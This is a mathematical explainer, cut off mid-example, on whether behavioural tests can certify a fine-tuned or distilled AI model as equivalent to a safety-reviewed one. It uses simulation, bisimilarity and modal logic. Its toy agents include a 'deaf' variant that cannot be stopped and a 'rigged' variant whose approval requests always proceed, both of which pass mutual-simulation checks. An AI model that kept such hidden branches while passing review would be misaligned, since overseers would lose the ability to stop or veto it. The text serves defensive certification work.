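# Mutual Simulation, Bisimilarity and Whether Behavioural Tests Can Certify a Modified AI Model

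## Reference models, modified models and transition systems

Mutual simulation and bisimilarity are relations from concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies systems that run at the same time and interact. Each defines exactly what it means for two systems to behave alike. Bisimilarity is stricter. It implies mutual simulation, but some systems that simulate each other are not bisimilar.

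The gap matters in AI safety when a developer changes a language model that has passed a safety review and wants to keep relying on that review. A new review takes time and money, and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI already provides for judging some models by reference to an earlier one. The model that passed the review is the reference model, and the changed model is the modified model. A certificate is a written claim that the modified model stands in a stated relation to the reference model, together with the evidence for it. Most of the difficulty is in specifying that relation. "Behaves the same" could mean that the two models can produce the same conversations, or that they also have the same options available at every point in those conversations. A certificate that leaves this vague is hard to check or refute.

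Developers change models in many ways, and two of them matter most here. The first, fine-tuning, is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific body of data, such as a company's support conversations. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Because the modified model starts from the reference model's weights, it usually keeps most of that model's behaviour. The developer chooses the data but not which behaviours change, and the changes can affect behaviour that has little to do with the subject of the data.

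Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student is usually smaller and needs less computation to run, and it need not share any weights with the teacher. Any similarity between the two models must come from the training examples, so there is less reason to expect it on kinds of input that the examples didn't cover.

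A developer normally compares the two models using an evaluation suite, which is a fixed collection of test inputs, each with a rule for scoring the response. Some inputs are exam questions, some are requests that the model should refuse, and some are simulated jobs in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. These are behavioural tests, meaning tests that use only what a system does or outputs and never its weights or internal activity. Equal scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they look, because two models can each fail ten items out of a hundred without failing any of the same ones. Even when two models agree on every item, the tests show only what the models did, not what else they could have done at the same point.

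### A small agent as a transition system

The standard way to describe the behaviour of both is as a transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. Formally, it is a triple (S, A, →), where S is the set of states, A is the set of labels, and → is a set of triples (p, a, p′), one for each step from state p to state p′ with label a. Such a step is usually written p —a→ p′.

Take an agent that starts a task and then either continues or accepts a stop command. Three states are enough for it (idle, working and halted), with three steps:

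- idle —start→ working
- working —continue→ working
- working —stop→ halted

Whoever draws the diagram decides how much activity one label covers. "Continue" might cover a single word of output or an afternoon of programming. In *The Linear Time*, a survey of ways to compare processes, van Glabbeek points out that some steps depend on something outside the process. The step labelled "stop" can only happen if somebody sends the command. Its presence in the diagram means that the agent would accept a stop command while working, whether or not one ever comes.

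A trace is the sequence of labels seen in one run. From idle, this agent's traces are the empty trace and "start" followed by zero or more "continue"s, with or without a "stop" at the end. This set is infinite, although the diagram has only three arrows. An activity log records traces, so it can show that the agent continued four times and then stopped, but not how the agent would have responded to a stop command that nobody sent.

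In the state "working", two steps are possible, and the diagram doesn't show how one is chosen. This is an open choice, meaning that the description assigns no probabilities to the steps. Van Glabbeek explicitly allows a transition system to leave unspecified how a system chooses between alternatives, and whether a probability distribution applies at all. Here the open choice represents a decision by the user. *Preliminaries*, a thesis chapter on communicating systems, traces other open choices to two programs competing for the same resource, to detail that the modeller has abstracted away, and to parts that a specification deliberately leaves open.

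A system is deterministic if the trace so far is always enough to identify its current state. In symbols, if a sequence of labels σ can lead from p to q and also from p to r, then q = r. The small agent is deterministic even though it has an open choice, because "continue" and "stop" are different labels and the trace shows which one occurred.

Now give the agent one more state, deaf, in which it can continue but cannot stop:

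- idle —start→ deaf
- deaf —continue→ deaf

The label "start" now leads to two different states. Someone who has watched this agent start and then continue six times cannot tell whether it would still accept a stop command. Both possibilities fit the log until somebody sends the command.

### Trace equivalence, simulation and bisimilarity

The simplest relation to ask for is trace equivalence. Two states p and q are trace equivalent if exactly the same traces are possible from each: Tr(p) = Tr(q), where Tr(p) is the set of traces from p. (Two systems are equivalent if their starting states are. For the formal definitions one draws both systems in a single diagram, side by side, so that a relation can pair a state of one with a state of the other.)

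Trace equivalence comes from the study of formal languages, which concerns the strings of symbols a machine accepts. In the lecture slides *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic*, Sobociński finds it adequate for a machine that has no contact with the outside world while it computes. Machines that accept the same strings can still look very different to an observer who interacts with them as they run. An agent that takes commands halfway through a task is an interactive machine of this kind.

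A state q simulates a state p if q can match every step of p with a step that has the same label, and can keep matching from the states that the two steps reach. Formally, a relation R between states is a simulation if, whenever (p, q) is in R and p —a→ p′, there is some q′ with q —a→ q′ and (p′, q′) in R. State q simulates p if some simulation contains (p, q).

Suppose a modified agent has lost the stop command, so that its only steps are idle₀ —start→ working₀ and working₀ —continue→ working₀. The reference agent simulates it, as shown by the relation containing the pairs (idle₀, idle) and (working₀, working). The modified agent does not simulate the reference agent, because working can take a stop step that working₀ cannot match. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Game Characterisation and Variants of Strong Bisimulation*, introduce simulation with such one-sided cases in mind, where one system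 extends another with new features. One could truthfully write in a safety certificate that the modified agent never does anything the reference agent could not do, even though the modified agent has no way to stop.

An obvious repair is to require mutual simulation, which textbooks mostly call "simulation equivalence", meaning that q simulates p and p simulates q. This requires two simulations, R₁ containing (p, q) and R₂ containing (q, p), but R₂ need not be the inverse of R₁. A state can therefore be matched with different states in the two directions. Mutual simulation differs from bisimilarity only because of this freedom.

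Bisimilarity takes the freedom away. Two states are bisimilar if a single relation does the matching in both directions at every stage. A relation R is a bisimulation if, for every pair (p, q) in R:

- whenever p —a→ p′, there is a q′ with q —a→ q′ and (p′, q′) in R;
- whenever q —a→ q′, there is a p′ with p —a→ p′ and (p′, q′) in R.

Two states p and q are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair (p, q). After each matched step, the two systems must again be in bisimilar states, so that each can match any step the other takes next.

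Bisimilar systems need not have the same internal layout. A version of the agent might alternate between two working states, planning and acting. "Start" leads to planning, "continue" leads from planning to acting and from acting back to planning, and "stop" leads from either of them to a halted state. This version has four states and the original has three, so the states cannot be matched one to one. The two agents are still bisimilar. The relation pairs idle with idle, halted with halted, and the original's working state with both planning and acting. A reader can check the two clauses on these four pairs by hand in a few minutes, even though the agents can run forever.

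Bisimilar states always simulate each other, and states that simulate each other always have the same traces. Simple counterexamples show that neither converse holds in general. For deterministic systems, though, all these relations coincide, an observation that van Glabbeek credits to David Park. The original agent and its planning-and-acting version are both deterministic, so comparing their full trace sets would have given the same result more simply. The choice of relation starts to matter when one label can lead to states with different futures, as in the agent with the deaf state.

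### What Milner and Park wanted the relations for

Simulation is about a decade older than bisimulation. *where simulation came from* (2025), a blog post about the early manuscripts of the British computer scientist Robin Milner, traces it to a handwritten memo of 1970. Milner had noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward form because it is fast, while thinking in terms of a more natural form such as lists or sets. The memo sets out how the real program simulates the ideal program in the programmer's head "that never got written". If the ideal program is correct and the real program simulates it, then the real program is correct too, so one can do the difficult part of the reasoning on the ideal program, where it is easier.

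A certificate for a modified model is meant to transfer a safety review in roughly the way that Milner transferred a correctness proof. The analogy is limited because Milner had both programs written out, so he could list the pairs of related states and check the clauses for each one. Nobody has a list of a large language model's states in a form that would allow this.

Bisimulation followed around 1980. Pous and Sangiorgi report in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements* (2019) that Park formulated it in 1981, refining ideas of Milner's, to define when two processes are equal in behaviour. Milner needed such a definition for the calculus of communicating systems he had been developing, a very small language for describing programs that exchange signals. In *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, Park was looking for ways to model programs that share a machine fairly and never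 terminate, and he obtained from Milner's simulation a general method for proving that two descriptions of such behaviour are equivalent. Sangiorgi finds in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011) that modal logicians and set theorists discovered bisimulation independently at roughly the same time.

Van Glabbeek orders many notions of sameness by strictness, with trace equivalence as the most permissive and bisimilarity close to the strictest. He holds that theory cannot determine which one is "true". The suitable choice depends on the environment in which the system will run and on what its users care about.

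### The matching game

Bisimilarity is easier to grasp as a game between two players, a challenger who claims that the systems differ and a defender who claims that they match. The rules here follow Noll and Thiemann, who call the challenger the "attacker". Each system begins in its starting state. In every round the challenger picks one of the systems and makes a step in it, and the defender must answer with a step with the same label in the other system. The next round begins from the two states just reached, and the challenger may switch systems. A player who cannot move loses, and if play goes on forever the defender wins.

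Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, a way to win however the challenger plays. If they are not bisimilar, the challenger has one. A bisimulation in effect gives the defender a list of the pairs of states that are safe to be in. The two clauses of the definition guarantee that from a safe pair, every challenge has an answer leading to another safe pair. In the game between the original agent and the planning-and-acting version, the defender can answer every "continue" with "continue" until the challenger gives up or sends a stop, which the defender can also match.

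The simulation game has the same rules, except that the challenger must stay in one system throughout and the defender always answers in the other. If the challenger plays the agent without a stop command and the defender plays the original agent, the defender wins, because the original agent can match every "start" and "continue". If the challenger plays the original agent instead, the challenger wins in two rounds by playing "start" and then "stop", which the defender cannot match.

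Mutual simulation requires the defender to be able to win two separate games, one with the challenger confined to the first system and one with the challenger confined to the second. In the bisimulation game, the challenger may switch systems between rounds, which Noll and Thiemann give as the reason bisimilarity is the stronger relation. The challenger can make a step in one system, see which state the defender chooses in reply, and then switch systems and make the next move from that state. For some pairs of systems, the challenger can win only by switching in this way.

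Both players can see the complete diagrams and always know which state each system is in. Someone who tests a language model through its outputs has only a transcript. To switch systems as the challenger does, the tester would have to pause the reference model and the modified model at matching points partway through a run and try more than one next step from there.

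## Why systems that simulate each other can still differ

Even systems with only three or four states can simulate each other without being bisimilar. The three pairs below are standard examples, and each resembles a way that modifying an agent could go wrong. In every pair, the modified agent is a copy of the reference agent with one extra "start" step, which leads to a state with fewer possibilities than the state reached by the original "start" step.

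Concurrency theorists write such systems as short expressions. Each letter stands for a step, letters in a row happen in that order, and a plus sign marks an open choice. The expression ab describes a system that does a, then b, then nothing more. The system a(b + c) has one a step, which leads to a state where b and c are both possible. The system ab + ac has two a steps, one leading to a state where only b is possible and the other to a state where only c is. The systems a(b + c) and ab + ac have the same traces.

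### The hang pair: ab and ab + a

Let a be "start" and b be "finish". The reference agent starts a task and finishes it. The modified agent can do that too, but it can also start and hang. Its states carry a prime to keep them apart from the reference agent's:

- Reference: idle —start→ working, working —finish→ done
- Modified: idle′ —start→ working′, working′ —finish→ done′, idle′ —start→ hung

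The modified agent simulates the reference agent by the relation R₁ = {(idle, idle′), (working, working′), (done, done′)}, because it has a copy of every step the reference agent can take. The reference agent simulates the modified agent by R₂ = {(idle′, idle), (working′, working), (done′, done), (hung, working)}. The last pair is needed because when the modified agent starts and hangs, the reference agent matches that step by starting normally. It then has nothing left to match, since a hung agent takes no more steps.

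The agents are not bisimilar. A bisimulation containing (idle, idle′) would have to match the step idle′ —start→ hung, and the reference agent's only start step leads to working. It would therefore have to contain (working, hung), but working can finish and hung cannot.

### The deaf pair: a(b + c) and a(b + c) + ab

Let a be "start", b "continue" and c "stop". After starting, the reference agent can continue or accept a stop command. The modified agent can start in the same way, but it also has a second way to start, after which it can only continue.

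- Reference: idle —start→ working, working —continue→ continued, working —stop→ halted
- Modified: a primed copy of these steps, and also idle′ —start→ deaf, deaf —continue→ continued′

R₁ is again {(idle, idle′), (working, working′), (continued, continued′), (halted, halted′)}, which pairs each reference state with its copy. R₂ reverses these pairs and adds (deaf, working). The deaf state's only step is "continue", which the working state can match, and the resulting pair, (continued′, continued), is in R₂.

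Bisimilarity fails one step after the start. Any bisimulation that relates the start states must include the pair (working, deaf), for the same reason as before, but working can take a stop step that deaf cannot match.

This is the earlier agent with the deaf state, limited to two-step runs. The argument also holds if "continue" loops, as it did there. The difference is harder to notice than a hang, because the two agents in the deaf pair have the same complete runs: "start" then "continue", or "start" then "stop". A hanging agent leaves a log that ends after "start", and no complete run of its reference agent ends there.

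### The approval pair: a(bc + bd) and a(bc + bd) + abc

Here a is "start", b is "ask", c is "proceed" and d is "stand down". The reference agent starts and asks for approval, and asking can lead either to proceeding or to standing down. The modified agent also has a second way to start, after which asking always leads to proceeding.

- Reference: idle —start→ working, working —ask→ approved, working —ask→ refused, approved —proceed→ finished, refused —stand down→ withdrawn
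- Modified: a primed copy of these steps, and also idle′ —start→ rigged, rigged —ask→ approved′

R₁ is {(idle, idle′), (working, working′), (approved, approved′), (refused, refused′), (finished, finished′), (withdrawn, withdrawn′)}. R₂ consists of these six pairs reversed, plus (rigged, working). When the modified agent asks from the rigged state, the reference agent matches this move by asking and being approved, after which both can proceed.

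Showing that these agents are not bisimilar takes one more step than before. A bisimulation would have to contain (working, rigged), and both of these states allow only "ask". But the only transition from rigged that can match working —ask→ refused is rigged —ask→ approved′. The bisimulation would therefore also have to contain (refused, approved′), which is impossible because the first agent can then only stand down and the second can only proceed.

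### Why the two simulations do not combine

Each of the three pairs compares aY with aY + aX, where Y simulates X but the two are not bisimilar. aY + aX simulates aY because it contains a copy of aY. aY simulates aY + aX because it can match the step to X with its own step to Y, which simulates X. The two systems are not bisimilar because aY can reach only Y after a, and Y is not bisimilar to X. In the hang pair, X is a system that does nothing. In the deaf pair, X is b and Y is b + c. In the approval pair, X is bc and Y is bc + bd.

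So a modification can add a worse branch anywhere and preserve mutual simulation, as long as the better branch remains. A certificate of mutual simulation alone would be correct for the deaf pair, even though the modified agent, when started, can enter a state where no stop command works.

Barbosa's *Bisimulation* (2012) defines a bisimulation as a relation R such that both R and its inverse are simulations. In the hang pair, R₁ does not meet this definition because its inverse cannot match the step into hung. The inverse of R₂ is not a simulation either, because it contains (working, hung) and hung cannot finish. The union of R₁ and the inverse of R₂ still contains (working, hung), and removing that pair leaves the step into hung unmatched again. Barbosa uses these same two systems to warn students that similarity in both directions is not bisimilarity.

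In the matching game for the approval pair, the challenger wins by switching systems once. It begins in the modified agent with the "start" move to rigged, and the defender must reply by moving to working. The challenger then switches to the reference agent and plays working —ask→ refused. The defender must answer with rigged —ask→ approved′, and cannot match the challenger's next move, "stand down". If the challenger has to stay in one agent for the whole game, the defender wins, whichever agent that is.

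### Hennessy-Milner logic

Whenever two finite systems are not bisimilar, there is a formula that is true of one and false of the other. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised the language for these formulas around 1980. It has four constructions:

- T is true at every state.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at p if φ and ψ are both true at p.
- ¬φ is true at p if φ is not.
- ⟨a⟩φ is true at p if there is some step p —a→ p′ such that φ is true at p′.

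[a]φ abbreviates ¬⟨a⟩¬φ and means that φ is true after every a-step, so [a]φ is true when no a-step is possible.

These formulas are true of the modified agent's starting state in each pair and false of the reference agent's:

- Hang pair: ⟨start⟩¬⟨finish⟩T. The agent can start in such a way that it cannot then finish.
- Deaf pair: ⟨start⟩¬⟨stop⟩T. It can start in such a way that it cannot then be stopped.
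- Approval pair: ⟨start⟩[ask]⟨proceed⟩T. It can start in such a way that, however asking turns out, it can proceed.

Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, give the formula for the approval pair. Because of the automatic case, the formula is also true of an agent that starts and then cannot ask at all. Adding "∧ ⟨ask⟩T" after the start excludes such an agent. Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann (2021), in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, list a simpler formula for the same pair, ⟨start⟩¬⟨ask⟩⟨stand down⟩T, which uses a single negation instead of "for every step".

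Negating a separating formula gives a property that the reference agent has and the modified agent has lost. This form is often closer to what a safety reviewer would write. For the deaf pair, the negation is [start]⟨stop⟩T, which means that after every start, the agent can be stopped. For the approval pair, negating the simpler formula gives [start]⟨ask⟩⟨stand down⟩T, which means that after every start, it is possible to ask and then stand down.

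Each of these formulas must contain a negation or a "for every step", because formulas built only from T, ∧ and ⟨a⟩ can't distinguish systems that simulate each other. If the systems are finitely branching, meaning that only finitely many steps are possible from any reachable state, then q simulates p exactly when every formula of this restricted kind that is true at p is also true at q.

To prove one direction, suppose q simulates p and ⟨a⟩φ is true at p. Then p has an a-step to some p′ where φ is true, and q can match it with an a-step to some q′ that simulates p′. By the same argument applied to the shorter formula, φ is true at q′, so ⟨a⟩φ is true at q.

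For the other direction, suppose every negation-free formula true at p is true at q, and let p —a→ p′. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the states that q can reach by an a step. If none of them satisfied every negation-free formula true at p′, then for each qᵢ there would be a negation-free formula ψᵢ true at p′ and false at qᵢ. Then ⟨a⟩(ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ) would be true at p and false at q, contrary to the assumption. So some qᵢ satisfies every negation-free formula true at p′, and the relation "every negation-free formula true at p is true at q" is therefore a simulation.

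Two mutually similar states satisfy exactly the same negation-free formulas. But when one takes a step, mutual similarity guarantees only that the other can match it by reaching a state that satisfies at least the same negation-free formulas, and possibly more. In the deaf pair, working satisfies every negation-free formula that deaf satisfies, and also ⟨stop⟩T.

Adding negation lets the logic distinguish states that simulate each other but are not bisimilar. If φ is true at p and false at q, then ¬φ is true at q and false at p, so in the full logic the relation "satisfies at least the same formulas" is symmetric. It is still a simulation, by the same argument, and a symmetric simulation is a bisimulation. Conversely, bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. For finitely branching systems, therefore, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy-Milner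 logic.

The restriction to finite branching matters because a formula is finite. For example, one system might be able to start a run of exactly n "continue" steps for every number n, while a second system can do the same but can also start a run that continues forever. A finite formula covers only a fixed number of steps, so it cannot distinguish the endless run from a long enough finite one. No finite formula therefore separates the two systems, but they are not bisimilar, because the first system can match the endless run only by starting a finite one, which eventually stops. Logicians can remove the restriction by allowing infinite conjunctions. An exam question in the University of Cambridge's *Topics in Concurrency* (2004) asks students to prove the result for simulation with infinite conjunctions, right after asking them for two terms that simulate each other without being bisimilar.

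### Ready simulation and van Glabbeek's spectrum

Some relations are stricter than mutual simulation but weaker than bisimilarity, and the most useful here is ready simulation. Let I(p) be the set of labels on the steps possible from p. A relation R is a ready simulation if it is a simulation and I(p) = I(q) for every pair (p, q) in R, so that matched states offer the same next actions. Two systems are ready simulation equivalent if there is a ready simulation in each direction. As with mutual simulation, the two relations may differ.

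Ready simulation rejects the hang pair, because the hung state offers nothing and working offers "finish". It also rejects the deaf pair, where only working offers "stop". It accepts the approval pair, even though the modified agent has lost an option, because the loss shows up only a step later. In R₂, the states rigged and working both offer only "ask", and every other pair consists of a state and its copy.

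Bloom and colleagues proved that formulas in which negation appears only directly in front of a single action, as in ¬⟨stop⟩T, characterise ready simulation. The formulas for the hang and deaf pairs have this form, but any formula separating the approval pair must negate something longer.

Bloom and colleagues also use the approval pair to argue that bisimilarity is too strict. Their theorem covers every programming language whose operators follow a certain general format, which includes nearly all the operators proposed for process languages. If two systems are ready simulation equivalent, replacing one with the other in any program in such a language leaves the program's set of complete runs unchanged. They conclude that bisimilarity is a good tool for proving programs correct but a poor definition of correctness, since it draws distinctions that nobody could observe. The format even allows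 operators that copy a running system, but copying alone is not enough to tell the rigged state from the working one, because an observer would also need to know that they had seen every possible outcome of asking.

Their argument is more persuasive for programmers choosing a notion of equality than for a safety certificate, because the modified agent really can enter a state where the request for approval is a formality. If no available test can show this, that is a reason to weaken the certificate's claim or look for evidence other than tests.

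Van Glabbeek calls his ordering of equivalences the linear time – branching time spectrum, and it covers twelve from the literature. (It leaves out systems governed by chance.) The part that matters here has two routes, each listed from the most permissive relation to the strictest:

- trace equivalence, completed trace equivalence, failures equivalence, ready simulation equivalence, bisimilarity
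- trace equivalence, mutual simulation, ready simulation equivalence, bisimilarity

Completed trace equivalence compares complete runs as well as traces, so it detects when a run ends early. Failures equivalence also compares which steps can be impossible at the end of a trace. A failure of p is a pair (σ, X) of a trace σ and a set of labels X such that p can perform σ and reach a state where no step with a label in X is possible. Two systems are failures equivalent if they have the same failures.

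The table shows which relations hold for each pair. The last column compares a(bc + bd) with abc + abd.

| Relation | Hang pair | Deaf pair | Approval pair | a(bc + bd) and abc + abd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Completed trace equivalence | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Failures equivalence | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mutual simulation | yes | yes | yes | no |
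| Ready simulation equivalence | no | no | yes | no |
| Bisimilarity | no | no | no | no |

Neither mutual simulation nor failures equivalence implies the other. The deaf pair shows that mutual simulation does not imply failures equivalence. Its agents simulate each other, but only the modified agent can start and then be unable to stop, so only it has the failure (start, {stop}).

The last column of the table shows the reverse, where two systems have the same failures but one cannot simulate the other. The system a(bc + bd) is the reference agent of the approval pair, which leaves the outcome open until it asks. In abc + abd the outcome is settled at the start. Their failures are the same because after "start" every state of either system allows only "ask", and after "start, ask" each system may be in a state that allows only "proceed" or in one that allows only "stand down". But abc + abd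 cannot simulate a(bc + bd), because it has to choose one outcome when it answers "start", and the challenger can then play the other. The formula ⟨start⟩(⟨ask⟩⟨proceed⟩T ∧ ⟨ask⟩⟨stand down⟩T), which contains no negation, is true of a(bc + bd) and false of abc + abd. Van Glabbeek uses the same two systems to show that even ready trace equivalence, which compares the available actions at every point of a run, does not imply mutual simulation.

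Ready simulation equivalence implies both relations but is still weaker than bisimilarity, and further relations lie between the two. Applying the recipe above with the hang pair as X and Y gives an example. Let a be "wake", b "start" and c "finish". The two systems are then a(bc + b) and a(bc + b) + abc. The first wakes into a state from which it may start and then hang. The second has an extra way to wake, after which it never hangs. Because X and Y simulate each other, the two systems satisfy 2-nested simulation equivalence, which is stricter than ready simulation equivalence and requires matched states to be mutually similar. They are still not bisimilar. Bisping and colleagues give the formula that separates them, which here is ⟨wake⟩¬⟨start⟩¬⟨finish⟩T, with one negation inside another. Deeper nesting gives an endless series of stricter relations, all weaker than bisimilarity.

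For small systems, an algorithm by Bisping and colleagues finds such formulas automatically. It measures each formula by counting features such as how many steps deep it looks, how many negations it nests and how many steps each negation covers. The algorithm uses a variant of the bisimulation game in which a negation is a move that swaps the two systems, and it returns the separating formulas with the smallest counts. These formulas show which equivalences in the spectrum hold and which fail. Run in a web browser on published examples, the algorithm took between 30 and 250 milliseconds per pair, but the computation needed grows exponentially and the method is not meant for systems with thousands of states. An earlier version missed a formula with smaller counts for one pair of systems and so wrongly reported that a relation held. *Generalized Equivalence Checking of Concurrent Programs*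 (Bisping, 2025) extends the approach to equivalences that ignore a system's internal steps.

### Why the relations coincide for deterministic systems

Park's result is that none of these distinctions arises between two deterministic systems. The proof uses the fact that each sequence of labels leads from a deterministic state p to at most one state, so every state reachable from p is also deterministic.

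Let R be the set of all pairs (p, q) of deterministic states with Tr(p) = Tr(q). To show that R is a bisimulation, take a pair (p, q) in R and a step p —a→ p′.

1. The label a is a trace of p, so it is a trace of q, and there is a step q —a→ q′. Since q is deterministic, q′ is the only state that q can reach by a.
2. Let σ be any trace of p′. Then aσ is a trace of p and therefore of q. So q can do a, reach some state, and do σ from there. That state can only be q′, so σ is a trace of q′.
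3. Let σ be any trace of q′. Then aσ is a trace of q and therefore of p. Since p is deterministic, p′ is the only state it can reach by a, so σ is a trace of p′.

Hence Tr(p′) = Tr(q′), so (p′, q′) is in R. The same argument with p and q swapped covers the steps of q. R is therefore a bisimulation, and trace-equivalent deterministic states are bisimilar. Every relation in the spectrum implies trace equivalence and follows from bisimilarity, so for deterministic systems they are all the same relation.

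Mutual simulation guarantees bisimilarity when both systems are deterministic, but not when only one is. In the hang and deaf pairs, only the reference agent is deterministic, and the two agents simulate each other without being bisimilar. If the reference agent is deterministic and every trace of the modified agent is also a trace of the reference agent, then the reference agent simulates the modified one. (Step 2 still works with "is included in" in place of "equals", and it uses only the determinism of q.) For the same argument to show that the modified agent simulates the reference agent, the modified agent must be deterministic. For example, ab + ac has exactly the same traces as the deterministic system a(b + c) but does not simulate it.

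Determinism also depends on the labels. If the log of the deaf pair recorded the extra step as "start without stop handling" instead of "start", the modified agent would be deterministic, and the new label would appear in its traces but not in the reference agent's. A more detailed log can therefore turn a difference in open choices into a difference in traces, if whoever writes the log can tell the two starts apart.

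## Choosing what the certificate should claim

A safety review of an agent might find that it never deletes a log, that it never pays before asking, and that a user can stop it after every start. A certificate is useful if it lets these findings apply to the modified model without a second review. Its writer should therefore choose the weakest relation between the original and modified models that preserves all the findings. A stricter relation requires more evidence and rules out more harmless changes.

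The first two findings rule something out, while the third guarantees that something is possible. Some relations preserve every finding that rules something out but almost none that guarantee a possibility.

### Findings about every run

The weakest candidate is trace inclusion, the claim that every trace of the modified model is also a trace of the reference model. If this holds and no trace of the reference model contains "delete log", then no trace of the modified model does either. The same is true of any sequence of steps that the reference model never takes, such as paying before asking.

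In one-way simulation, the reference model simulates the modified one, and more of the reference model's properties carry over. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen describe this relation as the branching-time counterpart of trace inclusion and show how the matching extends from single steps to whole runs. Every run of the modified model therefore has a run in the reference model that matches it at every point.

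Branching-time logics can express both "on every run from here" and "on some run from here", and can nest one inside the other. The universal fragment of such a logic allows only "on every run" and negates only basic facts about a state. If the reference model simulates the modified model, every universal formula true of the reference model is true of the modified one. In Hennessy-Milner logic, the universal formulas are those built from T, F (which is false everywhere), "and", "or" and [a]. The result follows from the earlier one about formulas without negation, which still holds when those formulas can include "or". If the modified model violates a universal formula, it satisfies a formula without negation that describes the violation. For example, if it violates [delete log]F, it satisfies ⟨delete log⟩T. The reference model then satisfies the same formula without negation, so it violates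 the universal formula too.

Trace inclusion doesn't guarantee this much. Suppose the reference agent has two ways to start, one after which it can only read private files and one after which it can only send email. It satisfies [start]([read]F ∨ [send]F), meaning that after every start, either reading or sending is impossible. A modified agent with a single way to start, after which it can do either, has exactly the same traces. But somebody who takes control of it after the start can now choose. The reference agent doesn't simulate this modified agent, so a certificate of one-way simulation would have been false, as it should be. (The two claims come apart only because the reference agent is nondeterministic.)

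The usual theorem for transferring findings of the form "every run eventually finishes" assumes that every state has at least one step leading out of it. In the hang pair, the reference agent simulates the modified agent and always finishes if it keeps going, yet the modified agent can start and hang. A modeller can fix this by giving each dead end a loop labelled "nothing happens". The modified agent's hung state then has a step that the reference agent's working state lacks, so the reference agent no longer simulates the modified agent.

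"After every start, a stop is possible" lies outside the universal fragment because its formula, [start]⟨stop⟩T, has a "possible" inside an "every". The deaf pair shows that a modified agent can lose this property even though it and the original simulate each other. The second simulation adds a guarantee that pure abilities are preserved, such as ⟨start⟩⟨stop⟩T, which means that there is some way to start after which a stop works. The agent may still start in another way, after which the user cannot stop it.

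### "No worse" and lost abilities

Bisimilarity would carry over all of these findings. The obvious objection is that it is too strict. A company fine-tunes a model to change its behaviour, so a modified model that matched the reference model at every step would mean the fine-tuning had failed. Improvements also violate bisimilarity. If the reference agent could delete logs and the modified agent can't, the two aren't bisimilar, even though no reviewer would mind the change. Reviewers want assurance that the modified model is no worse than the reference, which is a one-way claim.

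One-way simulation has the right direction, but as it stands it is too strict for most fine-tuning. If a support agent has learned to issue refunds, for example, the reference agent cannot match that step. One remedy is to use coarser labels. The RWTH Aachen slides compare two drinks machines, one that settles on coke or soda as soon as the customer pays and one that lets the customer choose after paying. If the labels distinguish the drinks, the second machine simulates the first, but the first does not simulate the second. If the labels record only "pay" and "drink", the machines are bisimilar, so each simulates the other. A certificate could similarly put all routine customer service under one label and reserve separate labels for the steps that the findings mention. It would then make no claim about differences within routine service, so using a single label there needs its own justification.

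The more serious objection to "no worse" is that one-way simulation permits lost abilities. An agent that does nothing passes, because it has no behaviour for the original to match. The agent from the start of the report that had lost its stop command also passes. Many safeguards are abilities, such as stopping, asking for approval, refusing, or handing a task over to a person. A model that has lost them can be much more dangerous to use, even if it can do nothing new.

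Ready simulation fixes part of this, even when checked in only one direction. It requires matched states to offer the same next actions, so a modified agent matched with a stoppable one is also stoppable, and [start]⟨stop⟩T still holds. But it can miss the loss of an option two steps away, as in the approval pair, where the modified agent no longer satisfies [start]⟨ask⟩⟨stand down⟩T. Ready simulation also rejects the modified agent that can no longer delete logs, because its available actions have changed.

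Modal refinement, another relation from concurrency theory, fits the need better. The certifier marks some of the reference model's steps as required. A relation R between states of the modified model and states of the reference model is then a refinement if, for every pair (p, q) in R:

- whenever p —a→ p′, there is a q′ with q —a→ q′ and (p′, q′) in R;
- whenever q —a→ q′ is one of the required steps, there is a p′ with p —a→ p′ and (p′, q′) in R.

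This is one-way simulation if no steps are required and bisimulation if all of them are. In the deaf pair, requiring "stop" is enough to make the check fail, because the deaf state has to be paired with working and can't match its stop step. In the approval pair, the certifier would require both the ask step that leads to refusal and the "stand down" after it, and the modified agent fails one step later. An agent that no longer deletes logs passes if nobody marked that step as required. However, somebody has to write the list of required steps, and the certificate doesn't guarantee that the modified agent keeps an ability left off it.

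| Claim about the modified model | Findings that carry over | A finding it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inclusion | A given sequence of steps never happens | After every start, reading or sending is impossible |
| The reference model simulates it | Everything in the universal fragment | After every start, a stop is possible |
| Mutual simulation | The same, plus pure abilities | After every start, a stop is possible |
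| The reference model ready-simulates it | The universal fragment, plus which actions are available at each point | After every start, it is possible to ask and then stand down |
| Modal refinement | The universal fragment, plus abilities that rest on required steps | Any ability that nobody marked as required |
| Bisimilarity | Everything expressible in Hennessy-Milner logic | None |

### Closeness within a margin

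All of these relations either hold or fail, which is awkward for language models because they sample their words from probability distributions. Probabilistic bisimilarity requires matched states to have exactly equal probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Further training shifts almost every probability a little, so almost any modified model fails. A certifier could instead measure the distance between the models and claim that it is below a margin.

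A bisimulation distance does this. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, give the usual form, which comes from reinforcement learning:

d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + γ · W(P(s), P(t))

Here R(s) is a score for state s, P(s) gives the probabilities of the states that may follow s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later differences count for less. W is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total amount of movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Moving an amount m of probability from state u to state v adds m · d(u, v) to the total. Although the definition of d refers to d itself, only one d satisfies it.

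For example, suppose that "continue" is a loop in the deaf pair and that the modified agent enters the deaf state in 5% of starts. A state scores 1 if a stop would work there and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9.

- The working state and its copy are at distance 0.
- The working state and the deaf state differ in score by 1, and both agents then continue and remain where they are. So d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10, the largest distance possible here.
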